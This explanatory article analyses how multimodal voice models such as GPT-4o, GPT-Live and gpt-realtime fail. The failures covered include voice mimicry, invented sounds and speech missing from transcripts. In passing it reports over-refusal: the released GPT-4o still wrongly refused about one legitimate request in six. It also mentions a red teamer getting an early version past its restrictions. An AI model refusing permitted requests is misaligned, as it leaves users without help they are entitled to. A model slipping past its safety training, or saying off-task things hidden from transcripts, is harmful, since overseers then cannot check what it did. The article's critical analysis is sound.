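# How training on voice, text and images together changes the way AI models fail

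## How one model is trained on text, sound and images

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one modality, or kind of data, such as text, sound or images. Chatbots began as text models, and developers at first gave them a voice by attaching separate speech software. In May 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced GPT-4o, which accepts text, audio, images and video and can answer in text, audio or images. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) describes it as a single network that handles all of these. Other developers have since built similar models, including ERNIE 5.0 from the Chinese technology company Baidu.

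Multimodal models make the same mistakes as text models, along with some new ones. A voice assistant may reply in the user's own voice, or become less accurate when a radio is playing in the room. Mixed training may cause these new failures, since one set of parameters has to process words, sounds and images. But a model that gains speech also gets new ways to receive and send information, different training data and another round of corrective training, and any of these could be the cause.

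### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, the units of a sequence. In text a token is usually a word or a piece of one, and a program called a tokenizer replaces each piece with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the sequence so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that this token would have scored higher. For a text of n tokens, training minimises the loss

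L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n.

The loss at a position is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Pre-training is the main training run, over a very large collection of data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep a set voice or manner. The formula does not require tokens to represent text, so the same method can be extended to sound and images.

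### Getting sound and images into the sequence

A digital recording is a list of measurements, commonly tens of thousands per second, and is far too long to use directly. One way to shorten it is with a codec, a pair of networks that engineers first designed for compression. An encoder turns short stretches of sound into codes, and a decoder rebuilds the sound from them. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, residual vector quantization. The encoder finds the nearest match for a stretch of sound in a learned list, called a codebook. It then takes what the match missed and looks that up in a second codebook, and so on. Each lookup yields one token.

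Mimi is the codec inside Moshi, a voice model released by Défossez and colleagues in 2024. It converts sound sampled 24,000 times a second into 12.5 steps a second, with one token from each of eight codebooks at each step, according to *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which reworks Moshi for Hindi. A second of speech therefore becomes 100 tokens, where a transcript might need three or four. Each codebook has 2,048 entries, compared with 32,000 in Moshi's text vocabulary, according to *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025).

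Mimi's designers trained the first of its eight codebooks to carry content, and the other seven carry acoustic detail. Much of the literature calls the content tokens "semantic", but Arora and colleagues prefer "phonetic" because the tokens track speech sounds more than meaning. Phonetic tokens drop much of what identifies a speaker. Codec tokens keep it, so a network that learns to predict them learns to predict voices along with words. Some such ability is necessary for the kind of voice mimicry that OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports from testing.

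A model can also take in images and sound without a codebook of discrete tokens. A language model turns each text token into a vector, a list of numbers, before the first layer processes it, so vectors from a picture or a sound can go in the same sequence. An encoder, usually one that another project has already trained, produces these vectors. A projector (many papers write "adapter") then converts them into the size and kind that the language model takes in. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) lists two popular forms of projector for speech: a small network that resizes each vector, and a Q-Former, which reduces the encoder's output to a fixed number of vectors.

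For images, the unit is generally a patch. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) resized images and video frames to 224 by 224 pixels. In one variant, they fed the network 14-by-14-pixel squares directly, which gave 256 units per image. Their standard set-up used vectors from a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed during training.

Continuous vectors keep fine detail, but a model cannot pick its next vector from a list, so the loss above does not cover image output. Tong and colleagues added a second loss for turning noise into an image's vectors, and trained the network on a weighted sum of the two. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses discrete codes for the images it generates and continuous features for those it reads, because compressing images into codes loses detail needed for reading them. *LongCat-Next* (2026) presents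 a model that uses discrete tokens throughout. Models "trained on images" can therefore represent images differently, and a weakness of one format may not appear in another.

### Cascade, adaptation and joint training

The oldest design for a voice assistant is the cascade, a chain of three models. The first transcribes speech, the second generates a text reply, and the third converts that reply to speech. ChatGPT's original Voice Mode worked this way, with average delays of 2.8 seconds using GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds using GPT-4. The language model received only a transcript. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had no direct access to tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and could not laugh or sing in reply. Transcription errors also pass to the later models. Arora and colleagues still call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, and it is useful in research because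 it adds speech to a text model without altering the model.

Adaptation starts from a finished text model and trains it further on speech or images. LLaMA-Omni, for example, attaches a speech encoder and an adaptor to Llama, a text model from Meta. The language model first learns to answer spoken questions. Its weights are then frozen while a speech generator learns to say the answers aloud. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaMA-Omni as a test case because it keeps Llama's vocabulary, so any change in how it handles text must come from the fine-tuning. Other adapted models add speech tokens to the vocabulary.

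In joint training, one network learns from several modalities together from the start or an early stage. Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0, a commercial-scale example, on text, images, video and audio from the beginning. Baidu argues that this avoids a "seesaw" in which one ability improves as another gets worse. The claim is plausible, but comparisons with other companies' models cannot test it because those models also differ in data and size.

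Models also differ in how much the modalities share. ERNIE 5.0 sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks without regard to the token's modality. Tong and colleagues by default gave text and vision separate feed-forward layers (one of the two main parts of each block in such networks), because this lowered the loss on text and improved the handling of images.

Readers can easily confuse a product's architecture with its training history. Moshi is a speech-to-speech model, which means it takes in sound and produces sound without passing everything through a transcript. It is also an adapted model, because its developers first trained a text model called Helium and then added audio. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as "end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", meaning that one network handles all three, but this description could apply whether or not that network began as a text model.

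OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) announced a full-duplex voice model, which listens and speaks at the same time. It passes harder questions to a separate model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. A wrong answer from ChatGPT's voice may now come from either model or from the handover between them.

A spoken question can illustrate what each design keeps. *WavChat*, a survey of voice systems (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses the example "My phone won't turn on, what should I do?", which calls for a different reply depending on whether the speaker sounds cheerful or sad. Suppose a sad speaker asks it with a radio on in the background.

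| | Cascade (original ChatGPT voice) | Adaptation (LLaMA-Omni) | Joint training (ERNIE 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the language model | Nine words of text | Vectors that can carry tone and some of the radio as well as the words | Codec tokens for words, timbre and intonation, possibly with traces of the radio |
| What has gone by then | The sadness and the voice; the radio too, unless the transcriber took it for speech | Whatever the encoder and adaptor discard | Whatever the codec discards |
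| What the language model produces | Text | Text, from which a generator makes phonetic tokens | Codec tokens for words and voice together |
| Where the voice of the reply comes from | The text-to-speech model | A separate program that turns phonetic tokens into sound | The model's own tokens, steered by a stored description of the desired speaker |

Sadness in a speaker's voice may reach the model without affecting its answer. If the training examples pair a spoken question with the reply that its transcript would have received, nothing in the loss pushes the weights to respond to tone. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) credit speech-to-speech training with preserving details that transcription loses. The user would rather the model ignored some of those details, such as a radio playing in the background.

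### What counts as a new failure

A failure mode is a way that a model repeatedly goes wrong under describable conditions. A single mistake or a slightly lower average score doesn't count. Text-only models have several failure modes, which any claim about multimodal training must use as its baseline. They invent facts, such as court cases or quotations, and state them as fluently as true ones. They are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user too readily, such as by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. They also give harmful answers when a request is reworded, and refuse to answer harmless questions.

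The last of these, refusing legitimate requests, occurs in voice models as well as text models. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but still to recognise a famous quotation when someone reads it aloud. An early version responded correctly in 83% of the cases that called for refusal and 70% of those that called for an answer. After post-training, the figures were 98% and 83%, so the released model still mishandled about one legitimate request in six. Other failures, such as switching into the user's voice, cannot occur in a text model. Some multimodal failures are therefore new, while others already occur in text models but at a different rate.

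### Four explanations and how to separate them

**The mixed training changed the shared weights.** In this explanation, learning sound or images worsened the weights, the numbers that the model also uses for text. One version is modality competition, in which a model that learns two modalities together ends up worse at each than separate models trained on the same data per modality. To isolate the effect on text, researchers can train two models from scratch with the same architecture and text, add sound or images to only one, and test both on text alone. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) holds text at 250 billion tokens, varies the multimodal data from none to 75 billion tokens, and repeats this at six model sizes up to 3 billion parameters (another word for weights). Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about level.

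Whether adding images seems to hurt a model's performance on text depends on what the experimenters hold equal. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), models trained on both text and images do about as well on text as a text-only model that has seen the same number of text tokens. With equal compute, the text-only model leads by 0.5 to 3.9 points, because 30% of the mixed models' training sequences were images with text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would therefore see weaker text performance, even though the images did not damage what the model learned from its text. Two models with the same average score can also fail on different questions.

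**The model can fail on its new inputs and outputs.** It may handle text as well as before but fail when the question or answer is spoken. An input can be tested by giving the same model the same question in two forms, which outsiders can also do with a commercial product. Wang and colleagues did this and also tested the text model before adaptation. The 8-billion-parameter text model scored 58.7% on a set of general-knowledge questions. After fine-tuning on speech, it scored 55.7% on the written questions, a loss of 3 points, and 38.7% on the spoken ones, a further loss of 17.

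Those 17 points could arise because the encoder represents the words poorly or because the language model makes poor use of a good representation. If a cascade built on the original text model fails on the same recordings, mixed training is an unlikely cause. The recordings also need checking. OpenAI made many of its GPT-4o voice tests by converting written questions to speech with a synthesiser, and warned that an apparent model error might come from the synthesiser. It also scored most answers from transcripts, which don't capture a strange voice or a stray sound effect.

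Adding images to training also changes the text a model learns from, because images usually come with captions, which are short and unlike ordinary prose. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) contrasts captions with interleaved documents, which are web pages with their pictures left in place. The text in these documents is much closer to what a language model normally learns from. If a model's prose gets worse after training on captioned images, the cause may be the captions rather than the images.

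Tong and colleagues came close to separating the effect of images from the effect of their captions. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus about as many multimodal tokens. On held-out web text, adding video without text did no harm and may have helped slightly, while adding captioned images gave the worst result of the mixtures. They suspect the wording of the captions was responsible, and the caption sets less like web text did more harm, though they compared only three. On a second collection, of text less like the training data, every mixture did worse than the text-only model, so the video runs do not rule out some harm from images themselves. A more direct control would be to train a text-only model on the captions without the images.

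**Post-training covered one modality better than another.** A model may have learned to refuse a dangerous request from thousands of written examples and very few spoken ones. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers take one pre-trained model, vary only its post-training, and test every version in both modalities. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports such a comparison for text and images. Before further post-training, accuracy was 23.2 percentage points higher on text than on matching questions with images. Further post-training on text alone widened the gap to 26.8 points, while mixing generated images into the text narrowed it to 16.7. All three versions had the same pre-training, so it can't explain the differences between them. These figures measure accuracy, so testing whether refusals behave the same way requires a separate experiment that gives each version harmful requests as text,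 speech and images.

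## What developers found when they tested their voice models

In August 2024 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o, a report on the risks it had tested for and the safeguards it had added. On rare occasions during testing, GPT-4o replied in the voice of the person talking to it. OpenAI classed this accidental voice mimicry as "unauthorized voice generation", a category that also covers deliberate impersonation, such as a fraudster uploading a clip of someone and asking for a speech in that person's voice.

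### The "No!" recording

Red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave before its release, did much of the testing. OpenAI recruited more than 100 of them from outside the company, who together spoke 45 languages, and gave them successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, 10 people tested early versions in exchanges of one message and one reply. In the second, 30 people tested versions that had some safeguards, and could hold longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested later versions and candidates for release. In the last, 65 people talked to the model live through ChatGPT's iPhone app.

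Live conversation is a better way to check for mimicry than OpenAI's automated tests. Most of those tests used synthesised speech, which OpenAI warned might not represent the background noise and cross-talk of real use.

OpenAI published one recording of the failure. In it, GPT-4o bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice that resembles the red teamer's. OpenAI did not say which testing phase the recording came from, so it is unclear which safeguards the model had then. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, a news report on the card, describes the imitation as brief, though OpenAI gave no durations.

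In a footnote in the web version of the card, OpenAI linked some cases to short, often inaudible voice messages, which people tend to send when they cough or use the model hands-free in a noisy car. It added that live audio needs more turns than a text chat, and that more of these turns are cut off or malformed. This is only a correlation, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or how often the same conditions led to a normal reply.

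OpenAI did not publish a rate of mimicry either, and "rare" covers a wide range. The company reported in 2026 that more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. If each of them had one spoken conversation a week, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 150,000 cases a week, and a rate of one in a million would mean 150. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", but called the remaining risk minimal because a separate check ends the conversation when the voice changes.

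### Preset voices and a check on the output

OpenAI tried to train the behaviour away and also put a check outside the model. Each conversation with GPT-4o opens with a system message from the developer, which includes a sample of the voice the model should use. In all the audio examples for post-training, OpenAI's ideal reply used that voice. Training on these examples makes the model less likely to begin a reply in any other voice. In ChatGPT, OpenAI allowed only preset voices that it had created with voice actors.

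The outside check is a classifier, a separate model that compares the speaker in GPT-4o's output with the chosen preset voice as the audio comes out. If the two don't match, the classifier blocks the output. OpenAI reported that the classifier catches 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, but did not define how large a meaningful deviation is. The test material included clips in other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had used a voice from its prompt, and various human voices.

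OpenAI also reported that the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it flags, was 1.0 both in English and in a sample of other languages. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain a real deviation, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages.

This does not mean that the check wrongly ends 4% of all calls. That number depends on how many of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. Call this share s, the recall R and the precision P. The share of normal conversations that the classifier flags by mistake is then

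f = (s / (1 − s)) × R × (1 − P) / P.

Suppose that half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. The English figures, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1, would then mean that the classifier wrongly ends about 4.2% of normal conversations (0.04 / 0.96). If GPT-4o used a wrong voice in 100 of 100,000 real conversations, the classifier would correctly end those 100 but wrongly end about 4,160 others. If wrong voices were instead as rare in the test as in real use, the same precision would mean only about four wrongly ended conversations.

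| Test conversations with a wrong voice | Calls wrongly ended per 100,000, English | Calls wrongly ended per 100,000, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | about 4,160 | about 5,260 |
| One in 10 | about 460 | about 580 |
| One in 1,000 | about 4 | about 5 |

OpenAI did not publish the proportions. Its list of test material suggests that wrong voices were common, which would put the real number nearer the top of the table. OpenAI also acknowledged that the system ends more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English. The classifier had already performed unevenly across languages on the red teamers' recordings.

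These figures measure the classifier's performance, and the model's own tendency to mimic remains unknown. OpenAI compared how early and released versions of GPT-4o handled requests to identify speakers, but published no such comparison for mimicry, so readers can't tell how much the post-training helped. The classifier also needs some sound before it can recognise a voice, so a user may hear a moment of the imitation before the call ends.

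### Why a model might go on in the user's voice

OpenAI did not name a cause. A likely one is the way models learn to generate sound, and experiments from before GPT-4o support part of this explanation.

*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system trained on 60,000 hours of English speech and no text. Given three seconds of speech from someone not in its training data, the system continues the recording. It first predicts phonetic tokens for the content, then codec tokens for the voice. To measure how well the system preserved the voice, the researchers ran seven-second continuations through a classifier that could tell 291 speakers apart, and it picked the original speaker 92.6% of the time. Ten human listeners tried to tell the continuations from real recordings, and 51.2% of their 1,000 judgements were correct, which is no better than guessing.

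AudioLM learned to imitate voices by predicting the next slice of sound, without separate training in imitation. This works because the speaker rarely changes between one slice and the next. If the speaker in a recorded conversation changes every 10 seconds on average, and the codec takes 12.5 steps a second, as Moshi's does, the speaker stays the same at 124 out of 125 steps. A model that predicted a new voice at every step would have a high loss, so training pushes it to continue in the voice it has just received. Keeping the voice may even be easier than producing meaningful speech. When Borsos and colleagues trained a version on codec tokens alone, it preserved the speaker and the recording conditions, but the words were close to babble.

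Models that also learn from text can do the same. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which took a 7-billion-parameter text model and trained it further on more than 100 million hours of audio. Before post-training, the model continues a recording with the same speaker's timbre and intonation, and with background sounds such as applause. Given the opening of a debate between two people, it can continue both sides. Xiaomi supports these claims with sample recordings but no scores, so we don't know how reliably the model does this. But a conversation between a user and an assistant has much the same form as a debate, so the model can presumably produce the user's side too.

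Post-training has to teach such a model an exception: when the user's turn ends, the next sound should be in the assistant's voice. The exception only works if the model's input makes clear whose turn it is. Let q be the probability, implicit in the model's predictions, that the user is still speaking. The probability that the next sound is in the user's voice is then

P(user's voice) = q × a + (1 − q) × b,

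where a is the probability of that voice if the user is speaking, which is close to 1, and b is its probability if the assistant is speaking, which should be close to 0. As an illustration, set a to 1 and b to 0. If q is one in 100,000 after a clear question, mimicry will be very rare. If a cough or a cut-off message raises q to one in 20, so does the probability of mimicry. The error can then sustain itself, because each slice of sound that the model generates becomes part of the sequence from which it predicts the next one. A moment of the user's voice makes more of it likely.

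This explanation is an inference, but it fits the circumstances described in OpenAI's footnote. It also fits OpenAI's 2026 description of Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature that used GPT-4o's speech. OpenAI explained that turn-based voice models such as this one detected the end of a turn by silence, so a short pause or a background noise could end it too early. The explanation also requires assuming that the model took the user's voice from earlier turns, because an inaudible message contains little of it.

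A competing explanation is that the model may be copying the wrong voice sample. As a safeguard, OpenAI has GPT-4o take its voice from a sample in the system message, but the user's speech is another voice sample in the same input. A model that copied the wrong sample would give the assistant's answer in the user's voice, whereas one that confused the turns would produce words the user might have said next. The caption of the "No!" recording mentions only the change of voice. An experimenter with access to the model could separate the two explanations by cutting off user turns at random and checking whether the mimicked speech answers the user or continues the user's side.

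Both explanations require the model to receive the user's voice and to generate sound that can carry a voice. Neither requires that learning speech damaged the model's knowledge of text, or that learning text damaged its knowledge of speech. AudioLM preserved voices without any training on text. Mixed training could still make the slips more frequent, for instance by making the model worse at tracking whose turn it is to speak. OpenAI's tests can't show whether it does, because they cover one model and include no speech-only version for comparison.

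### Why a cascade does not mimic

A cascade that passes on only words can't fail this way. If its language model makes the same mistake about turns and writes the user's next sentence instead of an answer, the text-to-speech model will read that sentence aloud in the assistant's usual voice. Any chatbot can make this mistake, but it leads to mimicry only in a model that both receives and generates voices.

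Borsos and colleagues came close to this comparison when they had AudioLM regenerate recordings from their phonetic tokens alone, without the codec tokens. Phonetic tokens keep more of a recording than a transcript does. The classifier identified the original speaker only 3.2% of the time, compared with 92.6% when AudioLM had also received the codec tokens. Guessing would have given 0.3%, so the phonetic tokens did carry a trace of the speaker. The words mostly survived, with a speech recogniser getting 6.0% of them wrong in the new audio and 2.5% in the originals.

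Some speech-to-speech models also discard much of the voice. Xiaomi compared seven tokenizers for sound by converting English recordings into tokens and back. Software then scored how closely the resulting voice matched the original, with 1 being an exact match. Xiaomi's own tokenizer scored 0.85 and Moshi's scored 0.74, but the tokenizer of GLM-4-Voice, another voice model, scored 0.12. The score also reflects the conversion back to sound, so it doesn't show exactly which step lost the voice. But a speech-to-speech model that uses tokens like GLM-4-Voice's probably has much less information for mimicking a voice than one that uses Xiaomi's. This suggests that the risk of mimicry depends more on how much of the voice the tokens preserve than on whether the developer has combined separate models into one.

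Other developers offer voice copying as a feature. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) introduces a speech-to-speech model that copies a voice from a few seconds of reference audio. Its developers argue that earlier real-time dialogue models gave up fine control over the speaker's voice to gain speed. A cascade can also copy a user's voice, but only if the developer chooses to pass a recording of the user to a text-to-speech model that accepts voice samples. A model like GPT-4o receives the user's voice whenever the user speaks.

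Google's researchers had recognised a related danger in 2022. AudioLM could continue a stranger's speech so convincingly that they trained a classifier to detect its output. The classifier distinguishes synthetic speech from real speech, which helps against fraud but would not detect mimicry by an assistant, because everything an assistant says is synthetic, even in the correct voice. OpenAI's classifier had to check whether the synthetic voice was the right one.

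### Identifying speakers and guessing their traits

A language model that receives a user's voice can also make judgements about the speaker that a transcript would not support. OpenAI's rule on identifying speakers allows GPT-4o to answer when the words themselves identify the speaker, but the model should refuse to name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence. It should still name Abraham Lincoln as the source of "four score and seven years ago" when an unknown person reads those words out. The released GPT-4o followed this rule more often than an early version did.

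OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for "ungrounded inference", meaning guesses about traits that cannot be determined from sound alone, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion or occupation. It trained the model to answer cautiously when asked for "sensitive trait attribution", meaning guesses about traits that a listener could plausibly work out from a recording, such as accent or nationality. For example, the model could say that the speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

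The early version behaved correctly in 60% of the test cases on traits, and the released version in 84%. OpenAI combined both kinds of request in one score, so the errors in the other 16% could be guesses about someone's intelligence, refusals to describe an accent, or a mixture of the two. The card includes a recording of a red teamer getting an early version to bypass its restrictions and attribute a sensitive trait to a speaker.

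Audio input makes this failure possible, because a text model receives no voice to judge. How often the failure happens seems to depend heavily on post-training, since the rates changed a good deal between two versions that took the same kind of input. OpenAI attributed the change to its safety training, but it did not hold everything else about the two versions constant, so the size of the training's effect is uncertain.

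OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4o worked less well for some speakers than for others. It generated spoken test questions in 27 voices, based on English speakers from many countries, and compared the results with those for three of its own preset voices. Scores on four sets of questions were slightly lower for the more varied voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was undemanding because it used only synthesised English speech. The red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent. In 2026 OpenAI still listed non-native accents in certain languages as a limitation of its newer voice model.

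### GPT-Live and cloning "by default"

The GPT-4o figures no longer describe the voice that most ChatGPT users hear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though nothing changed at that time for developers using it through OpenAI's programming interface. On 8 July OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live as the default for ChatGPT's voice feature and kept Advanced Voice Mode as a legacy option.

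GPT-Live is a full-duplex model, so it does not wait for a turn to end before it responds. If cut-off turns helped to cause mimicry in GPT-4o, this design removes one trigger. But listening while speaking may also make it harder for the model to keep its own voice separate from the user's when both talk at once. Measurements would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes three rounds of red teaming by people inside and outside the company. The first round took place before the model had received any safety training and provided a baseline for the other two. The testers worked without system-level safeguards, such as checks on the output. They found problems with sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, which OpenAI prioritized fixing. Voice cloning and impersonation were among the areas that OpenAI described as "policy-compliant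 by default".

OpenAI listed voice cloning among the areas where the early GPT-Live already met its policy. This is some evidence against the idea that a speech-to-speech model will readily copy people unless safety training stops it, since OpenAI probably wouldn't have listed cloning if the model had imitated testers every few minutes. But OpenAI gave no numbers to support the statement, and a small test can easily miss a rare failure. If GPT-Live mimicked its user in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who held 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of never hearing it. OpenAI didn't publish how many conversations its testers held or how many involved noise, coughing or interruptions.

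Cloning and impersonation usually refer to things a user asks for, which a tester can check by making the request. The list of categories the red teamers covered does not include accidental mimicry, the failure in the "No!" recording. They may have counted it under impersonation, or they may not have looked for it.

The model may still have received training about voices despite having "no safety training." OpenAI remastered ChatGPT's nine voices for GPT-Live, and a developer has to teach a model to speak in its product voices regardless of safety concerns. If that training came before the first round of red teaming, it might have been enough to prevent cloning. The full-duplex design or a change in the training data could also explain the result. To find the cause, OpenAI would have to test versions of GPT-Live that differ in only one of these respects, using the same noisy and interrupted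 conversations.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live mentions safeguards that prevent the model from imitating a real person's voice, but does not explain how they work. The system card gives no figures comparable to the precision and recall figures of 2024. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added a watermark called SynthID to supported audio from GPT-Live. The watermark can help prove afterwards that a recording came from an OpenAI model, but it does not stop the model from speaking in the user's voice.

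## What users and outside auditors recorded in released systems

A voice model can fail by mimicking its user, but released models have also produced sounds that nobody in the conversation had made. OpenAI announced more natural speech in Advanced Voice Mode for paying users in the 7 June 2025 entry of its running *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The known problems it listed included rare hallucinations that led to "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music".

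OpenAI wrote that these hallucinations "persist", which implies that they predated the upgrade. It was investigating them but gave no cause or rate. On 17 July it extended the upgrade to free users without reporting a fix. *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural*, The Decoder's news report on the June upgrade, mentions a user who heard an advertisement mid-conversation, although OpenAI did not serve ads at the time.

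Podcasts, broadcasts and online videos often include advertisements and music alongside speech. A model trained on such recordings learns to produce these sounds too, as MiMo-Audio learned to continue applause. Gibberish may have a different cause, since a model can produce convincing speech sounds without coherent words, as the babbling version of AudioLM did. OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings it used, so outsiders can only guess at the causes.

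### Background music and the post-training data

Developers who build phone services on OpenAI's models have heard music too. They use the Realtime API, which lets an application stream sound to and from a speech-to-speech model such as gpt-realtime. In *Generate music at the end of a conversation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user named andrea described a question-and-answer service that played music after the goodbyes, though its instructions did not call for any. This happened once, and andrea could not reproduce it. Another developer had run into the same fault early on and suspected the training data. After that developer gave the model a tool for ending the call, the music never came back.

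In recorded programmes, music often follows a farewell. A model that cannot hang up may have to keep producing sound after the conversation ends, and music is then a likely continuation. Two developers' experience is weak evidence for this explanation, but it would be easy to test by running the same calls with and without a tool for hanging up.

In another forum thread, *Random Music/SFX Realtime Model*, Srmuhs reported that the August 2025 version of gpt-realtime periodically produced music and sound effects, and that rewording the prompt had not helped. Another member, Sean-Der, asked a colleague about it, then replied that "we" had removed music background data from OpenAI's post-training. He suggested trying a smaller model, the December 2025 version of gpt-realtime-mini.

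Sean-Der is almost certainly Sean DuBois, an engineer at OpenAI. On the programmers' site Hacker News, Sean-Der says he works on Pion, a software library for live audio and video. OpenAI names DuBois as Pion's creator and an OpenAI employee. In *[BUG] Realtime API*, a forum thread from December 2025, a man called Sean with an OpenAI email address says he works on the Realtime API team. The reply about music therefore comes from an employee, who was passing on what a colleague had told him.

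This is good evidence that OpenAI's post-training data had included speech with background music, and that someone at the company thought the music worth removing. Srmuhs asked if the full-size model had received the same change, but the thread ends without an answer or a test result, so it is unknown whether the removal worked. Even if the smaller model had played no music, the cause might have been some other difference between it and gpt-realtime.

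Post-training data is a plausible source of the music because its examples teach the model what the assistant's own replies should sound like. Pre-training recordings teach a model that music can accompany speech, but post-training replies with background music teach it that the assistant's turn can contain music. If this is the cause, the problem comes from the choice of recordings, and a model trained on the same recordings without any text might also produce music. OpenAI could check by post-training one pre-trained model twice, with and without the music, and comparing the results on the same calls.

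### Speech that is missing from the transcript

In June 2026 a team testing a voice assistant inside an online survey posted *Bug Report* on the developer forum. The assistant used gpt-realtime-2, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, to explain protection plans for electronic devices. In the team's example, a customer said they lived in Germany. The assistant correctly listed six plans for the EU and should then have helped the customer choose one. Instead it offered to cancel the customer's subscription and gave an expiry date of "7/21", which nobody had mentioned.

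The transcript stopped after "I", the first word of the sentence about cancelling, while the audio went on for several more seconds. The application received no warning or error. Anyone who read the transcript would think the assistant had given a normal answer and been cut off. A text chatbot could also invent a cancellation, but the invention would appear in its log.

The team saw the fault two or three times in about two weeks. It did not report how many conversations it held, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

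Developers had described the same mismatch between audio and transcript in earlier models. In *Crazy Hallucinations by Realtime API unrecorded in transcript*, a developer testing a phone-ordering system asked for two bratwurst and heard the model talk for about 30 seconds about race relations in the United States. A second developer noticed that in such cases the signal for a completed response arrived long before the signal that the audio had stopped. In *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, the audio switched from Russian to Japanese as soon as the transcribed words ended. The developer who started the thread blamed function calls, in which the model asks the application to carry out an action, but others had the same problem without using them. One of them also heard the model mimic the user's voice.

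OpenAI has not explained the fault. A separate speech recogniser transcribing the finished audio would probably have picked up at least some of the extra words. The timing of the signals fits better with a model that generates text and sound as linked streams, in which the text can end while the sound continues. Stray markers in the text also suggest this design. The developer who started *[BUG] Realtime API* found markers in a transcript that combined "vq" with a number. These look like codebook entries, since "VQ" usually stands for vector quantization. *gpt-realtime-1.5 leaks audio control tokens* (2026), a repost of another forum report, describes audio markers in text output. OpenAI has confirmed neither interpretation.

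A company that supplies software to car dealers described a call in the December 2025 thread. While waiting for data from another program, the model suddenly said that it had just got promoted at work and wished Dad were there to share the moment. The caller remarked that this was weird, the model agreed, and the call went on. The speech was in the company's recording but not in the transcript. The developers worried that another customer's conversation had leaked into the call.

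However, a developer in the *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling* thread had already transcribed almost the same speech from an earlier model in mid-2025. In both versions, the speaker ends by thanking someone for being "by my side through all of this". Two unconnected callers are very unlikely to have used the same sentences months apart, so both models probably memorised a passage from shared training data rather than leaking speech between live calls. In a third passage, from the older thread, the speaker thanks "my biggest fan" for their kindness in a similar tone. All three passages sound like material written for actors to read with feeling, though only a search of OpenAI's data could confirm that.

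The December thread also shows how unreliable a first account can be. Its author found video-game data and program code in three users' transcripts, and at first inferred that the users had heard normal speech because they did not react to it. The author later recalled that the users had kept asking whether anyone could hear them, so the audio might not have played at all. Without recordings, nobody could determine what the users had heard.

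### What a transcript check misses

Many checks on voice assistants use transcripts because text is cheap to store and search. OpenAI scored most of GPT-4o's spoken answers this way. Let r be the share of calls with off-topic speech, and h the share of those calls in which the speech is missing from the transcript. A reviewer who catches every visible fault will then measure

r × (1 − h).

Suppose 50 of 10,000 calls contain off-topic speech, and the transcript omits it in 45 of them. A reviewer who reads only the transcripts finds five of the 50 cases, and reading another 10,000 transcripts will not correct the undercount. A safety filter that reads only transcripts likewise cannot block harmful words that appear only in the audio.

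Counting forum posts does not give a failure rate, since people with normal calls have no reason to post. The closest thing to a rate is a developer's estimate, in *RealtimeAPI Producing Infinite Audio Deltas Near Function Call*, that the failure happens "maybe every 50 calls or so". When it does, the model sends endless silence or buzzing and repeats "calling function now", none of which appears in the transcript. The estimate is a rough guess about one application that made heavy demands on a fragile feature, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT.

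One remedy is to record the assistant's audio and transcribe it with a separate speech recogniser. This would probably have caught the invented cancellation, but it might handle unprompted music badly, because speech recognisers sometimes produce sentences from sounds that contain no speech.

### Whisper's invented sentences

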